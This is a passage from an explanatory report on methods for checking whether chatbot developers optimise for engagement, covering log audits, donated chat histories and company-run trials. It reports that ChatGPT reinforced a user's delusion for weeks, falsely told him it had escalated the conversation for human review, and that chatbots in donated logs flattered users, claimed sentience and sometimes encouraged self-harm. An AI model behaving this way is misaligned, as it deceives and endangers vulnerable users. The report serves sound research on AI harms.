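In 2026 Anthropic tried to reduce this reliance on its own judgment. Its *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* describes a pilot in which teams from Stanford, Oxford and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, wrote their own questions for Clio. Anthropic ran each team's questions on about 250,000 conversations from April and May and gave the researchers only the grouped results. Anthropic could object to their write-ups on grounds of privacy, safety, confidentiality or accuracy, but the researchers were free to publish unflattering findings. Anthropic also released the results the teams received.

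Letting outside researchers ask some of the questions is an advance on studies in which the company asks them all. None of the early findings Anthropic reported concerns attempts to prolong conversations, but a future team could use Clio, Anthropic's tool for analyzing conversation logs, to count how often replies end with an offer of more help and how often users accept.

Anthropic still chose the partners, drew the samples and reviewed the results before sharing them. It withheld or edited groups that described how users got around its safeguards, and told the researchers why. These groups covered 3 to 4.3 percent of the conversations in each study. That is a small share for research on common tasks, but about 40 to 56 times the rate of severe reality distortion in the December study. For a rare behavior, readers would need to know that none of the relevant conversations had been withheld.

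The questions were also hard to word. The teams tested them on WildChat, a public collection whose conversations they could read to check the answers. Some questions that worked there produced misleading categories on real Claude conversations, which are less casual. Anthropic removed all of Oxford's results for one question because it suspected bad wording. It also found that Claude tends to report a fault in every conversation unless the question lets it answer that there is none. A badly worded question about manipulation could therefore make a chatbot seem much more manipulative than it is.

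### Checking the sample and the classifier

A public register of questions would let readers see which ones a company had dropped. The pilot came close, since the teams fixed their questions before the main analysis and Anthropic disclosed the one it removed. But the teams did not publish the questions in advance, and neither company appears to have registered its own log studies.

An auditor could prevent a company from selecting only conversations that make it look good. The company would first publish a digital fingerprint of its full list of conversation ID numbers for a set period, such as a week. The auditor would then choose a random sample from the list. If the company later changed the list, it would no longer match the published fingerprint. To detect conversations left off from the start, the auditor could compare the number of conversations on the list with server records. No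 developer appears to have tried this.

The auditor could also measure the classifier's sensitivity by adding conversations with known contents, such as an assistant pleading with a user not to leave, and counting how many the classifier flags. A second developer's model could repeat the classification, because Claude currently judges its own behavior. Anthropic could run an openly available model on its own servers, without sending conversations elsewhere.

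Having people read some of the conversations would still be useful, since two models can make the same mistake. The auditors could limit this to conversations from users who had agreed, although those users may differ from everyone else.

### The privacy objection

People tell chatbots things they might not tell a doctor or a spouse, so it is reasonable to object to any new use of their conversations, even when filters are used to remove personal information. *Inside ‘Project Lily’* (Cox, 2026) reported in September that OpenAI was using hundreds of contractors to read real ChatGPT conversations, sometimes whole ones, and rate the replies. The contractors didn't see usernames, and OpenAI said it tried to remove personal information first, but it acknowledged that sensitive details could get through.

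*Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations* (Constantin, 2026) adds that reviewers could see a summary of ChatGPT's memories of the user, which sometimes indicated past uses and where the person might live. OpenAI warns on its page about the filter that the filter can miss unusual identifiers. OpenAI did not answer when asked before publication where it told users about human review, but it later pointed to a help page. Anthropic confirmed that it also has people review conversations from users who have switched on the relevant setting, and said it removes account identifiers first.

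The documents that Cox saw also show contractors training ChatGPT to be less sycophantic. Like the sycophancy scores that OpenAI used to train GPT-5, this is evidence that OpenAI worked to reduce flattery, but it doesn't rule out that OpenAI also rewarded its models for return visits.

Clio exposes far less than human review does, but it still carries some risk. In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) attacked a local copy of the system containing artificial medical conversations. Knowing only a target's age, gender and one symptom, they recovered the person's medical history in up to 65 percent of cases, and their answers were almost never wrong. The automated privacy check missed major leaks. The success rate fell when the system analyzed more conversations.

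Anthropic had privacy researchers at Imperial College London examine the pilot's results for two weeks, and they could not identify any user. Annamalai and colleagues reply that the audit considered too weak an attacker, since sharing results with more outsiders gives more people a reason and an opportunity to interfere. Anthropic considers such attacks possible but impractical. The two findings are compatible because the Imperial team studied finished results, while Annamalai and colleagues considered attackers who could influence what the system analyzed.

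A stronger protection is differential privacy, which adds random noise so that published results barely depend on any one person. Formally, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ only in one person's data, and any set of possible results S,

P(M(D) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε × P(M(D′) ∈ S)

where M is the analysis, including the noise, and a smaller ε means stronger privacy. Tamkin and colleagues found this hard to apply to Clio because it produces written descriptions. Annamalai and colleagues name another system, URANIA, that does offer formal guarantees.

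Counts are much easier to protect than descriptions, and an investigator of engagement mostly needs counts. The 0.076 percent in the December study corresponds to about 1,140 conversations. With ε = 1 and at most 20 conversations from each person, the usual method of differential privacy would add noise with a standard deviation of about 28. This is less than the sampling error of about 34, so the published rate would hardly change. Privacy is therefore a strong objection to releasing transcripts or detailed descriptions of small groups, but a weak objection to releasing well-protected totals. However, differential privacy does not show that the company counted the right conversations.

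### Linking logs to experiments

Even a perfectly audited log shows only what a chatbot did and how people used it, not what its developer wanted. To learn about the developer's aims, investigators would need to link each conversation to its model version and A/B test group. They could then compare released versions with rejected ones, as in the Alder and Birch example. Anthropic's pilot could not support this comparison because it drew a separate random sample for each study and did not follow users over time. The company would have to calculate return rates internally, then release totals for each test group alongside its launch decisions.

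Access to training components can reveal things that conversations alone cannot. Besides studying logs, Sharma and colleagues tested a preference model, a type of reward model used in training assistants like Claude. They had Claude write up to 32 replies to each of 360 artificial prompts and used the preference model to pick the best. The chosen replies were about as disempowering as the average reply. The ratings in the logs had suggested that users' approval might push Claude toward disempowering replies, but this preference model did little to favor them. The test covered only one preference model, however, and did not measure whether it favored replies that kept people talking.

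## Chat histories donated by users

Users can download their own conversations and give them to researchers, a practice called data donation. The developer does not control which conversations the researchers read. Donated histories can show in detail what a chatbot did to particular people and how its behavior changed between versions.

### The Brooks transcripts

In May 2025, Allan Brooks, a 47-year-old Canadian business owner with no history of mental illness, spent three weeks talking to ChatGPT about a supposed mathematical discovery. ChatGPT convinced him that the discovery was real and that the fate of the world depended on what he did next. *An ex-OpenAI researcher's study of a million-word ChatGPT conversation* (Nolan, 2025) reports that the conversation took about 300 hours, which is roughly 14 hours a day.

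Brooks let Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, analyze the transcripts, which run to more than a million words. According to *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis* (Adler, 2025), when Brooks realized that he had been misled, he told ChatGPT to report the conversation to OpenAI. ChatGPT replied that it would "escalate this conversation internally right now", and hours later it added that the conversation was marked for human review. Neither statement was true, and OpenAI confirmed to Adler that ChatGPT can't trigger a review or see whether automatic systems have flagged a conversation. Brooks also wrote to OpenAI's support team, which answered with advice on changing the name ChatGPT called him.

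Adler then applied classifiers that OpenAI had developed with the MIT Media Lab and published in March 2025. In a sample of 200 messages, more than 85 percent of ChatGPT's messages showed "unwavering agreement" with Brooks and more than 90 percent affirmed his uniqueness (Zeff, 2025, *Ex-OpenAI researcher dissects one of ChatGPT’s delusional spirals*). *Former OpenAI Employee Horrified by How ChatGPT Is Driving Users Into Psychosis*, by Landymore, quotes Adler's conclusion that anyone at OpenAI who had used these tools could have seen the warning signs. Adler told Nolan that the signal was disconnected from the company's other safety measures, but Zeff wrote that it was unclear whether OpenAI was running the classifiers at the time. OpenAI said that Brooks had used an earlier version of ChatGPT and that it had since improved how the chatbot responds to people in distress.

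One well-documented case proves that ChatGPT can reinforce a man's delusion for weeks and falsely tell him that it has reported it. This happened after OpenAI had withdrawn the April update to GPT-4o, so the update can't fully explain ChatGPT's flattery.

A single case can't show how common such episodes are, and Adler's percentages need a baseline. A rate of 85 percent would be far above normal if the classifiers flagged 20 percent of ChatGPT's messages in ordinary conversations, but much closer to normal if they flagged 70 percent. The transcripts also don't show what OpenAI did with the data. Judged by hours of use, Brooks would have looked like one of ChatGPT's most satisfied customers, but only OpenAI knows whether it treated such heavy use as a sign of success when it trained models or decided what to launch.

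### Nineteen delusional spirals

Brooks later helped find participants for *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, a study by the team that went on to build DelusionEval. The researchers obtained usable logs, many of them through a support group, from 19 people who reported psychological harm from chatbots. The logs contain 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations, the longest of which has 5,067. Most of the chats were with GPT-4o.

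After reading samples of the logs, the team listed 53 behaviors and narrowed the list to 28. A Gemini model then scored every message from 0 to 10 on how well it matched each behavior, and the team counted scores above a cutoff as matches. More than 70 percent of the chatbots' messages were sycophantic by this measure. In 37.5 percent, the chatbot attributed grand significance to the user or the user's ideas, and in 21.2 percent it misrepresented itself as sentient. Users expressed suicidal thoughts in 69 messages. The chatbot discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help in 56 percent of these cases, and encouraged or facilitated self-harm in about 10 percent.

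The percentages for the chatbots' behavior are probably too high on average. The researchers checked the Gemini model against human judgments, partly on 280 randomly chosen messages. The model flagged the relevant behavior in 49 of them, while a majority of the human raters found it in only 25. The count of suicidal messages is more reliable because two researchers read every message the model had flagged.

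The study notes that companies often deny optimizing for time spent, yet every participant encountered tactics that were correlated with longer conversations. This doesn't show that the tactics prolonged the conversations, partly because users often took the lead. Once a user had expressed romantic interest, for example, the chatbot was 7.4 times as likely to express it within the next three messages. The researchers also excluded logs without signs of delusion, so they had no comparison group of unharmed heavy users, who might have received just as much flattery.

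### Ordinary users over several years

Researchers have also collected histories from people who had not reported any harm. For *Bowling with ChatGPT*, Karnam, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026) paid 300 people for their histories, which contain about 825,000 exchanges between December 2022 and January 2026. For each exchange, GPT-4o labeled whether ChatGPT's previous message had ended with a suggestion or question and whether the user had taken it up. Users took one up in 18.3 percent of exchanges and ignored one in another 24.6 percent. The share of conversations in which the user followed at least one suggestion rose from about 11 percent before GPT-4o's release to almost 50 percent afterward.

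This looks like the pattern that engagement optimization would produce, but part of the rise may have occurred because conversations also became longer, giving users more chances to follow a suggestion. If users follow a suggestion in 5 percent of exchanges, they will follow at least one in 14 percent of three-exchange conversations and 40 percent of ten-exchange conversations. This effect also weakens the inference that following suggestions makes conversations longer. The label also covers requests for information that ChatGPT needed to answer.

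Another result from Karnam and colleagues is better evidence that ChatGPT itself changed. The share of its messages with humanlike language, such as "I am glad", rose from about 30 to 60 percent after mid-2024, while the rate at which users addressed it like a person stayed between 20 and 30 percent. The pattern was similar across topics, so a shift toward more personal subjects doesn't easily explain it. The change is consistent with OpenAI wanting a chatbot that people would return to, but also with it wanting one that was more pleasant to use.

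*Depression Symptoms and Relational Patterns in 187k ChatGPT Histories* (Sehgal, Folk and colleagues, 2026) linked chat histories to a survey. It compared 195 people whose answers indicated at least moderate symptoms of depression with 571 people who scored lower.

| | Lower scores | Moderate or worse symptoms |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations involving loneliness or isolation | 0.8% | 2.2% |
| Conversations between 11 p.m. and 5 a.m. | 9.7% | 14.2% |
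| Conversations seeking support (in a sample that was half health-related) | 5.3% | 11.3% |
| Sycophancy score of ChatGPT's replies | 3.83 | 3.86 |

The survey asked about the previous two weeks, but the histories went back much further, so the study can't show whether ChatGPT affected anyone's depression. The last row is more relevant to developers' aims. When Williams and colleagues trained a model on simulated approval, it learned to manipulate only the users who seemed susceptible. A survey lets researchers look for such targeting in a real product because it identifies vulnerable people independently of how the chatbot treated them. Sehgal and colleagues found slightly more uncritical agreement with the more depressed group, but the difference did not hold up once they controlled for topic, model and other factors.

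This is only weak evidence against targeting. Depressed people are not necessarily easy to manipulate, and if a chatbot singled out 2 percent of users, a group of 195 would include about four of those targeted users.

### How people donate

ChatGPT users can request an export under "Data Controls" in the settings. OpenAI then emails them a link to a compressed folder containing their chats in a file called conversations.json. Article 15 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, entitles people to a copy of the personal data a company holds about them. Article 20 entitles them to receive the data they provided in a machine-readable form and pass it on to someone else. Karnam and colleagues present their collection as an exercise of the right of access under Article 15. But half of their participants lived in the United States, where the GDPR generally does not apply to them, so the study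 also depended on OpenAI offering exports there.

Researchers can remove private details at several points. For *The Rise of AI Companions* (2025), Character.AI users exported their chats with a browser extension and could delete sensitive passages before uploading them. In *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (2026), which used histories from 1,252 people in India, Pakistan, Brazil and Nigeria, software replaced names and places with generic labels as soon as the files arrived. The most protective approach is to collect no text. *GPTFootprint* (2025) had participants run a short program on their own export and report only how many queries they had made. The program ran on Google's Colab service, and running it on the participant's computer would protect privacy better.

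Identifying details are hardest to remove from long conversations. Moore and colleagues used software to remove identifiers from the DelusionEval conversations, and eight team members checked the results by hand. They did not release the versions with hundreds of earlier messages because they could not reliably remove the identifiers from so much text. The tested models behaved worst in those versions, so other researchers can't easily repeat the most worrying part of the study. Removing names may not be enough, since what people discuss can reveal who they are. *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs* (2026) examines this problem.

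The consent form for *From Retrieval to Synthesis* (2026) warned donors that researchers could not delete a donated history on request, because they kept no link between the person and the file. Keeping a link would let donors withdraw their data but would make it less anonymous. Donors also cannot consent for the other people they mention, and Karnam and colleagues found information about family or friends in 12.8 percent of exchanges.

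### What the exports contain

According to Karnam and colleagues, ChatGPT's export includes the text and time of each message, the model used, conversations shared with others, uploaded files and a list of the replies the user rated. A researcher can therefore see which model wrote a reply and whether the user gave it a thumbs-up. But a model's name may stay the same through several updates, as GPT-4o's did in April 2025, so researchers also need the dates of those updates.

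The export also preserves replies that users rejected. ChatGPT stores a conversation as a branching tree, and asking for a new reply creates another branch, according to the appendix to *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*. The researchers kept one branch per conversation, which suited their purpose. The discarded branches could be valuable for a study of engagement, since Chai raised retention by training on retries. Researchers could use them to check whether later versions of ChatGPT moved toward the kinds of replies users had kept.

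The files that Karnam and colleagues list include no record of A/B test groups or notifications, so researchers can't tell which of two differing replies came from an experiment or whether someone returned because of a notification.

Researchers have published less about donated histories from other chatbots. For *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (2026), Amani, Lee and colleagues collected histories from 613 people, including 102 Claude users. The records contain prompts, replies and web searches, which is enough to count closing offers and see whether users accepted them. Google lets people download their Gemini activity through Takeout, which Indian participants in *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs* used to donate their search and YouTube histories. Before relying on Claude or Gemini exports, a team should request some from test accounts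 and check whether they list the model that wrote each reply and include ratings, test groups and notifications. If the model isn't listed, the team would have to infer it from the developer's release dates.

### Who donates

Developers choose what an export contains, but they can't leave out conversations that embarrass them, which is the main advantage of donated histories over a company's studies of its own logs. The drawback is that the sample includes only people willing to donate. In a collection described in *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (2026), 767 of 2,884 eligible ChatGPT users, or 27 percent, completed the study and donated. *From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026) reused an earlier survey of 303 companion chatbot users. Of these, 167 had agreed to donate, but 37 had sent only screenshots, which left 130.

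The direction of the bias depends on how researchers recruit. Recruiting from a support group overrepresents users who were harmed. Among the Character.AI users in *The Rise of AI Companions*, people who used the chatbot more intensively were less likely to donate, as were people with higher well-being. If extremely heavy users are 5 percent of all users and donate half as often as everyone else, they will make up only 2.6 percent of donors. The study statistically corrected for differences in who donated, but the correction is only as accurate as its model of who donates.

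Letting people pick individual conversations adds another bias. The 25 students in *MonitrLLM* (2026) used a browser extension to submit 194 conversations they considered worth reflecting on. Selection by users helps protect privacy and find memorable failures, but users may never think a chatbot habit such as ending every answer with an offer is worth reporting.

Even complete histories leave out chats that users deleted, and they rarely show why someone stopped using the chatbot or what happened afterward.

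Self-selection is less of a problem when researchers compare the same people at different times. Donors may be unusually lonely, but if they were equally lonely in March and April, loneliness can't explain why ChatGPT started asking them more questions in April.

### A panel for model updates

A study designed around such comparisons would recruit a representative panel of chatbot users and follow it through every known update. Participants would agree in advance to donate their chat histories every week, so that a good or bad conversation could not influence whether they took part. A program on each person's computer would read the export and send the researchers only the figures they need, such as active days, messages, model versions, closing offers and how often the person accepted them. Participants would also answer short surveys about whether their time had been well spent. With a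 browser extension and a phone app, the researchers could also record suggested follow-ups and notifications.

The April 2025 update would have been a good test because OpenAI withdrew it within days. If closing questions and return visits had risen after April 25 and fallen after the rollback, coincidence would have been less likely than if they had only risen. The researchers would have had to compare those days with the same days of other weeks, since the update was live over a weekend.

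Such a panel might need only about 1,900 participants. Suppose they send an average of 26 messages a week, and the change from one week to the next has a standard deviation of 20 messages across people. A panel of that size could then detect an average rise of 5 percent by the usual statistical standards. If 27 percent of those invited agreed to donate, researchers would have to invite about 7,000 people.

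Adding participants would not correct for events that affect everyone at once, such as the end of a school term. To account for these, researchers could compare ChatGPT users with people who used other chatbots in the same weeks, and repeat the comparison over many updates. When a new model is launched gradually, they could also compare people who already have it with people who are still waiting for it.

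The panel would still include only versions the developer had released to participants. If successive updates brought people back more often without making them more satisfied, regulators would have good reason to ask for the developer's test results, but the pattern would not prove what the developer had selected for.

European participants might be able to obtain some of the missing information. A record that someone was in a particular A/B test group is arguably personal data, so they could request it under Article 15 even if the ordinary export leaves it out. Researchers could then use the developer's random assignment to measure a change's effect on people. This would work only for large tests. If OpenAI tried a version on 1 percent of its users, a panel of 1,900 would include about 19 of them.

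## The OpenAI and MIT studies of loneliness and dependence

Donated chat histories rarely show whether a chatbot made anyone lonelier. An experiment that randomly assigns people to different versions of a chatbot can test that. In March 2025, OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab published such an experiment, along with an analysis of millions of real ChatGPT conversations. Neither study examined whether OpenAI optimizes for engagement, but they are a useful test of how far outsiders can rely on research a developer carries out with academics.

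### The randomized trial

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes the trial in full. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025) summarizes the trial and adds the analysis of real conversations.

The team enrolled 2,539 people, of whom 981 finished and received $100 each. Participants got a new ChatGPT account and had to use it for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. The researchers randomly gave each person one of three versions:

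- **Engaging voice:** spoken conversation, with a system prompt that made ChatGPT's personality more engaging than usual.
- **Neutral voice:** spoken conversation, with a system prompt that made it more distant and professional.
- **Text:** written conversation only.

They also randomly assigned each participant a daily task. Some discussed personal subjects such as a treasured memory, some discussed practical ones such as budgeting, and the rest talked about whatever they liked. That made nine combinations, with about 109 people in each.

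Questionnaires measured loneliness, contact with family and friends, emotional dependence, and problematic use (signs of addiction such as preoccupation or loss of control). The main results rest on different kinds of evidence.

| Comparison | Reported result | Type of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Either voice with text, at equal usage time | Less loneliness, dependence and problematic use with voice | Random assignment, adjusted for usage time |
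| Personal with open-ended conversations, at equal usage time | More loneliness, but less dependence and problematic use | Random assignment, adjusted for usage time |
| Heavier with lighter users | More loneliness, dependence and problematic use, and less contact with people | Correlation |
| End of the trial with the start | Less loneliness, but also less contact with people | Before and after, with no group that went without a chatbot |

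The adjustment for usage time weakens the first two results because the version of the chatbot may itself affect how long people talk. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an engaging voice lowers a person's dependence score by 0.05 at any given length of use. Suppose it also leads them to talk for five more minutes a day, and each extra minute raises the score by 0.02. The voice then raises dependence by 0.05 overall, but the adjusted analysis shows a fall of 0.05. The adjustment removes the effect of the extra minutes, which are the main concern for anyone worried about engagement optimization.

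Another problem is that the researchers first gave the questionnaires on dependence and problematic use at the end of the first week, so the starting values already include any effect of that week.

The finding that attracted most attention, that heavy users fared worse, is a correlation, because nobody assigned people to use ChatGPT heavily. Usage time had a correlation of −0.217 with the change in people's social contact, so it accounts for less than 5 percent of the variation in that change. Participants who had less contact with others at the start also tended to use ChatGPT slightly more. Someone whose relationship ended during the month might have both seen fewer people and talked more to ChatGPT.

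In their joint announcement, *Early methods for studying affective use and emotional well-being on ChatGPT* (OpenAI, 2025), the two institutions stressed that the engaging voice had not led to worse outcomes than the neutral voice or text. But with about 327 people using each version, a simple comparison could reliably detect only differences of about 0.22 standard deviations or more. A smaller effect could still matter in a product with hundreds of millions of users. The engaging voice also came from a system prompt, so the trial did not test the effects of training a model to keep people talking.

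### The analysis of real conversations

For the second study, OpenAI examined over 3 million conversations in Advanced Voice Mode, ChatGPT's spoken interface, because it expected speech to encourage emotional use. It selected as heavy users the 1,000 people who sent the most voice messages on any given day and followed them from then on. It compared them with a random sample of other voice users.

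Language models classified the conversations without anyone reading them. Five classifiers looked for broad themes such as loneliness, and 20 more for particular behaviors, such as a user seeking support or ChatGPT using a pet name. Two of these are especially relevant to engagement. One detects demands on the user, including clinginess, and the other detects ChatGPT expressing a wish, such as for the user to continue the conversation. Phang and colleagues list both among the classifiers that could flag heavy users' conversations more than twice as often as other people's. Part of the gap may be because longer conversations have more chances to contain such a message.

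Emotional use was concentrated among few people. The team examined about 6,000 heavy users who spoke mostly English. For most classifiers, the majority of these users had almost no flagged conversations. The top tenth had them regularly, and a few people had more than half of their conversations flagged. An average would hide this group. If emotional conversations made up 60 percent of the total for 1 percent of users and 0.5 percent for everyone else, the average across users would be only 1.1 percent.

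OpenAI also surveyed users through a pop-up on its website and received 4,076 responses, 1,743 of them from heavy users. Heavy users were slightly more likely to call ChatGPT a friend, but only a minority of either group did. Among the roughly 400 respondents whose conversations OpenAI could analyze, those who called it a friend also had more emotional conversations. People chose whether to answer, and the pop-up appeared only on the website, although the voice feature had started on phones.

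The two studies together show that usage data can mislead without random assignment. In an earlier sample of about 400,000 ordinary conversations, most classifiers flagged voice conversations three to ten times as often as text. In the trial, where people could not choose between text and voice, ChatGPT used more emotional language in text than in either voice. People who want emotional conversation probably choose to speak, so the difference in ordinary use is weak evidence of how voice affects them.

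### Who controlled the research

The papers' own declarations give a fairly clear division of labor.

| | Trial | Conversation analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Design | OpenAI and MIT | OpenAI, which consulted MIT on the survey questions |
| Data | Collected on OpenAI's platform, then passed to MIT | Held by OpenAI |
| Analysis | OpenAI and MIT | OpenAI |
| First-listed authors of the paper | MIT | OpenAI |

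Both papers have the same eleven authors, four from OpenAI and seven from MIT. Other accounts make the work sound more independent of OpenAI than it was. The joint announcement credits the trial to the MIT team alone. Gizmodo's *Lonely People Are Even Sadder After Using Chatbots, Research Finds* reported that OpenAI had given almost 40 million interactions to MIT for analysis, but the paper credits the analysis to OpenAI's staff.

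It is less clear who paid, because neither paper's acknowledgments name a funder. The $100 payments alone would have come to about $98,000, and OpenAI provided the accounts. The acknowledgments and the statement of contributions also leave open whether OpenAI could delay or block publication. An unwritten veto can have an effect even if it is never used, since academics who hope for more data may soften their wording without being asked.

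An ethics board approved the trial, and the team publicly registered its questions and hypotheses before the main study began. Outsiders can repeat part of the work because the questionnaires are standard, the added system prompts are in an appendix, and OpenAI released its classifiers' instructions, which Adler later used on the Brooks transcripts. But they can't redraw the sample of heavy users or check how often the classifiers erred on the 3 million conversations.

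### Sponsorship in other fields

Medicine has the longest record of comparing company-funded research with other research. Andreas Lundh and colleagues combined 75 of these comparisons, covering drug and device studies, in a Cochrane review, *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (2017). Company-sponsored studies were 27 percent more likely to report favorable effectiveness results and 34 percent more likely to reach favorable conclusions. Standard ratings of the studies' methods did not explain the gap. Sponsors can influence results in ways those ratings miss, for example by testing a product against a weak alternative or leaving a study unpublished.

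The choice of comparison matters in the ChatGPT trial too. Every participant used ChatGPT, so the trial could not show whether users ended up lonelier than non-users. Phang and colleagues list the lack of a non-user group among the things they would change. The omission may well have been an oversight, but it ruled out what would have been the most damaging finding.

A closer parallel is Meta's collaboration with outside academics to study Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 US election. The academics took no money from Meta and had the final say over what the papers said, while Meta's employees handled the raw data. Michael Wagner, a professor and the project's appointed observer, praised the research as rigorous but called the arrangement "independence by permission" in a 2023 article in *Science*. The academics depended on Meta's staff to learn what data existed and therefore what questions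 they could ask.

One of the project's experiments compared Facebook's usual feed with a chronological one. In 2024, Chhandak Bagchi and colleagues pointed out in *Science* that Meta had used emergency measures around the election that reduced misinformation in the usual feed. The comparison was sound for those months but a poor guide to Facebook at other times. A chatbot developer could cause the same problem by updating a model during a trial, so the researchers need a record of every change.

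### The case for working with developers

Academics accept these limits because they often have no other way to get the data. According to the Center for Humane Technology, a campaign group, long-term conversation records are so scarce that clinicians can't study effects over weeks and months, and independent experts can't check companies' safety claims. Only OpenAI could have found its 1,000 heaviest voice users on a given day. Recruiting such users from the general public would be slow and expensive.

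OpenAI also published results it might have preferred to avoid, which linked ChatGPT to loneliness. Platformer's *How chatbots could spark the next big mental health crisis* gave the company "real credit" for this, and contrasted it with Meta, which had done less research of this kind after a former employee leaked its internal studies. The credit is deserved, since a company intent on burying bad news would hardly have published these results. But the link was a correlation, which OpenAI could fairly attribute to lonely people seeking out ChatGPT. Outsiders also don't know whether the company ran other studies that it didn't publish.

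### Later trials without a developer in charge

Jason Phang of OpenAI told Platformer that the findings needed replication. Nobody appears to have repeated the trial's nine combinations, but researchers have since run experiments on related questions, choosing their own models and participants.

The largest study, which involved the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, is *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) by Hannah Rose Kirk and colleagues. It reports trials with 3,532 people in which the researchers adjusted a model's internal activity to make it more or less relationship-seeking. Over four weeks, people enjoyed the relationship-seeking versions less and less, yet showed growing signs of attachment and more interest in AI companionship. A month of use had no detectable benefit for their psychological or social health.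 This is direct evidence that people can want to return to a chatbot even as they enjoy it less.

Unlike the OpenAI and MIT trial, a trial by Rose Guingrich and Michael Graziano of Princeton included a comparison group that didn't chat with an AI. They assigned 183 people to either chat with an AI companion or play word games every day for 21 days, and found no significant overall effect on their social health. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) adds that, in a follow-up four weeks later, the word games had proved more habit-forming than the companion. With so few participants, the trial could have missed a modest increase or decrease in loneliness.

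Shorter experiments have been more favorable to chatbots. In one of the studies in *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024), people rated their loneliness before and after 15 minutes with a companion, a general assistant or a chatbot limited to tasks such as arithmetic and grammar. All three ran on GPT-4, so differences in the underlying model can't explain differences in the results. But people could feel less lonely after 15 minutes and still see no benefit after a month. In November 2026, *Self-Expansion Through AI* (2026) still described the findings on AI relationships and social well-being as positive, negative and conflicting, with effects that vary by age, attachment style and pattern of use.

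### OpenAI's grants and advisers

In December 2025 OpenAI offered up to $2 million for outside research on AI and mental health, in grants of $5,000 to $100,000. Matias and Epps (2025), in *Beware of OpenAI's 'Grantwashing' on AI Harms*, objected that even the largest grant was less than a sixth of the US National Institute of Mental Health's 2024 median project grant of $642,918. They argue that underfunded studies produce inconclusive results, and that this uncertainty helps companies avoid liability.

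The size and cost of trials support part of this argument. Reliably detecting a difference of 0.1 standard deviations between two groups takes about 1,570 people in each. At $100 per person, payments to participants alone would total $314,000, more than three times OpenAI's largest grant. If people dropped out at the same rate as in the OpenAI and MIT trial, researchers would have to enroll over 8,000 people. Smaller grants can still pay for useful work, such as testing a classifier or interviewing users, so inconclusive results are not inevitable.

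Matias and Epps consider the lack of data a greater obstacle than the lack of money, because OpenAI did not offer grant recipients records of how its systems work and how people use them. They also warn that researchers who accept company money can lose access to the people they need to study. In their own projects, bereaved families who blamed a technology company refused to talk to scientists it had funded.

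The members of OpenAI's expert council on well-being advise the company rather than investigate it. Matias and Epps call the scientists OpenAI recruited "genuinely credible" but note that they give their advice in private. Because the advice is private, outsiders have nothing to check, even if the advice is good.

### Which safeguards matter most

A written right to publish matters most. The company should have a fixed period, say 30 days, to check a draft for private information, but should not be able to reject the conclusions. Without that right, readers can't tell whether a reassuring study is typical of what researchers found or just the one the company allowed them to publish.

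Researchers also need their own copy of the trial data, including who received which version, who dropped out and what the developer changed during the trial. They should choose the comparison groups themselves and register them in advance. If conversations are too sensitive to copy, researchers could analyze them in a secure environment, provided they draw the sample themselves.

Who funds the research matters somewhat less. Meta's academic partners were unpaid but still depended on its staff, whereas a company-funded team with its own data and a firm right to publish could report findings that embarrass its sponsor. Funding can still influence which questions researchers ask. Matias and Epps support having AI companies commit 3 to 5 percent of their research budgets to independent safety science, a share modeled on what the Human Genome Project set aside for ethical, legal and social questions.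 An independent body could distribute the money so that no scientist depended on a particular developer.

### Effects and the developer's aims

Even with these safeguards, a trial measures a chatbot's effects on people, and developers with different aims can produce the same effects. Kirk and colleagues found that moderately relationship-seeking versions were both the most appealing and the most likely to create attachment. A developer that selected models by return rate might well end up with a moderately warm chatbot, but so might one whose designers simply thought moderate warmth was polite. A trial of the finished product would give the same result for both. A finding of no harm wouldn't rule out selection for return visits either, because such selection can also produce a chatbot that is simply more useful.

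OpenAI's own record shows the gap between its research and its launch decisions. About five weeks after the two studies appeared, the company released the flattering update to GPT-4o because, as Hill and Valentino-DeVries report, performance metrics outweighed its testers' doubts. Neither paper identifies those metrics.

A trial could provide evidence about the developer's aims by randomly assigning people to the released model or to a version the developer had rejected, then comparing return visits with loneliness, dependence and usefulness. This would extend the comparison between Alder and Birch to people's well-being. Researchers could run such a trial only if the developer gave them the rejected models and the test results its managers had seen when they chose which model to release.

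## Access compelled by law in the EU and the United States

The law can sometimes force a developer to hand over test results it would not share voluntarily, although often only a regulator or an opposing lawyer sees them. Schumacher (2026) reported in *EU puts ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under stricter rules* that on August 31, 2026, ChatGPT became the first AI chatbot to fall under the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA). In the United States, access comes piecemeal from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), state reporting laws, lawsuits and filings by publicly traded companies.

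### ChatGPT's new duties

The DSA's strictest rules apply to services with at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU. The European Commission classes ChatGPT as a very large online search engine, calling it a "hybrid service" that converses with users and also searches the web (*Commission Designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox Under Digital Services Act*). OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply with the additional rules. Article 40 of the DSA, reproduced in Prighter's *Data access and scrutiny*, covers access to data.

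| Duty | What OpenAI must provide | Who sees it first |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | An analysis of the service's risks, including harm to minors and to mental well-being | Regulators |
| Independent audit | A yearly check of its compliance with the DSA | Regulators |
| Regulators' access, Article 40(1) and (3) | Data needed to check compliance, and an explanation of how its algorithms work and how it tests them | Regulators |
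| Vetted researchers, Article 40(4) | Internal data for an approved project on risks to society | The approved researchers |
| Public data, Article 40(12) | Data that anyone can see in the product | Researchers, including those at non-profits |

OpenAI writes the risk assessment itself. The first companies the Commission designated, in April 2023, published their assessments and audits 19 months later. At that pace, ChatGPT's would appear in March 2028. OpenAI may remove confidential passages from the published versions.

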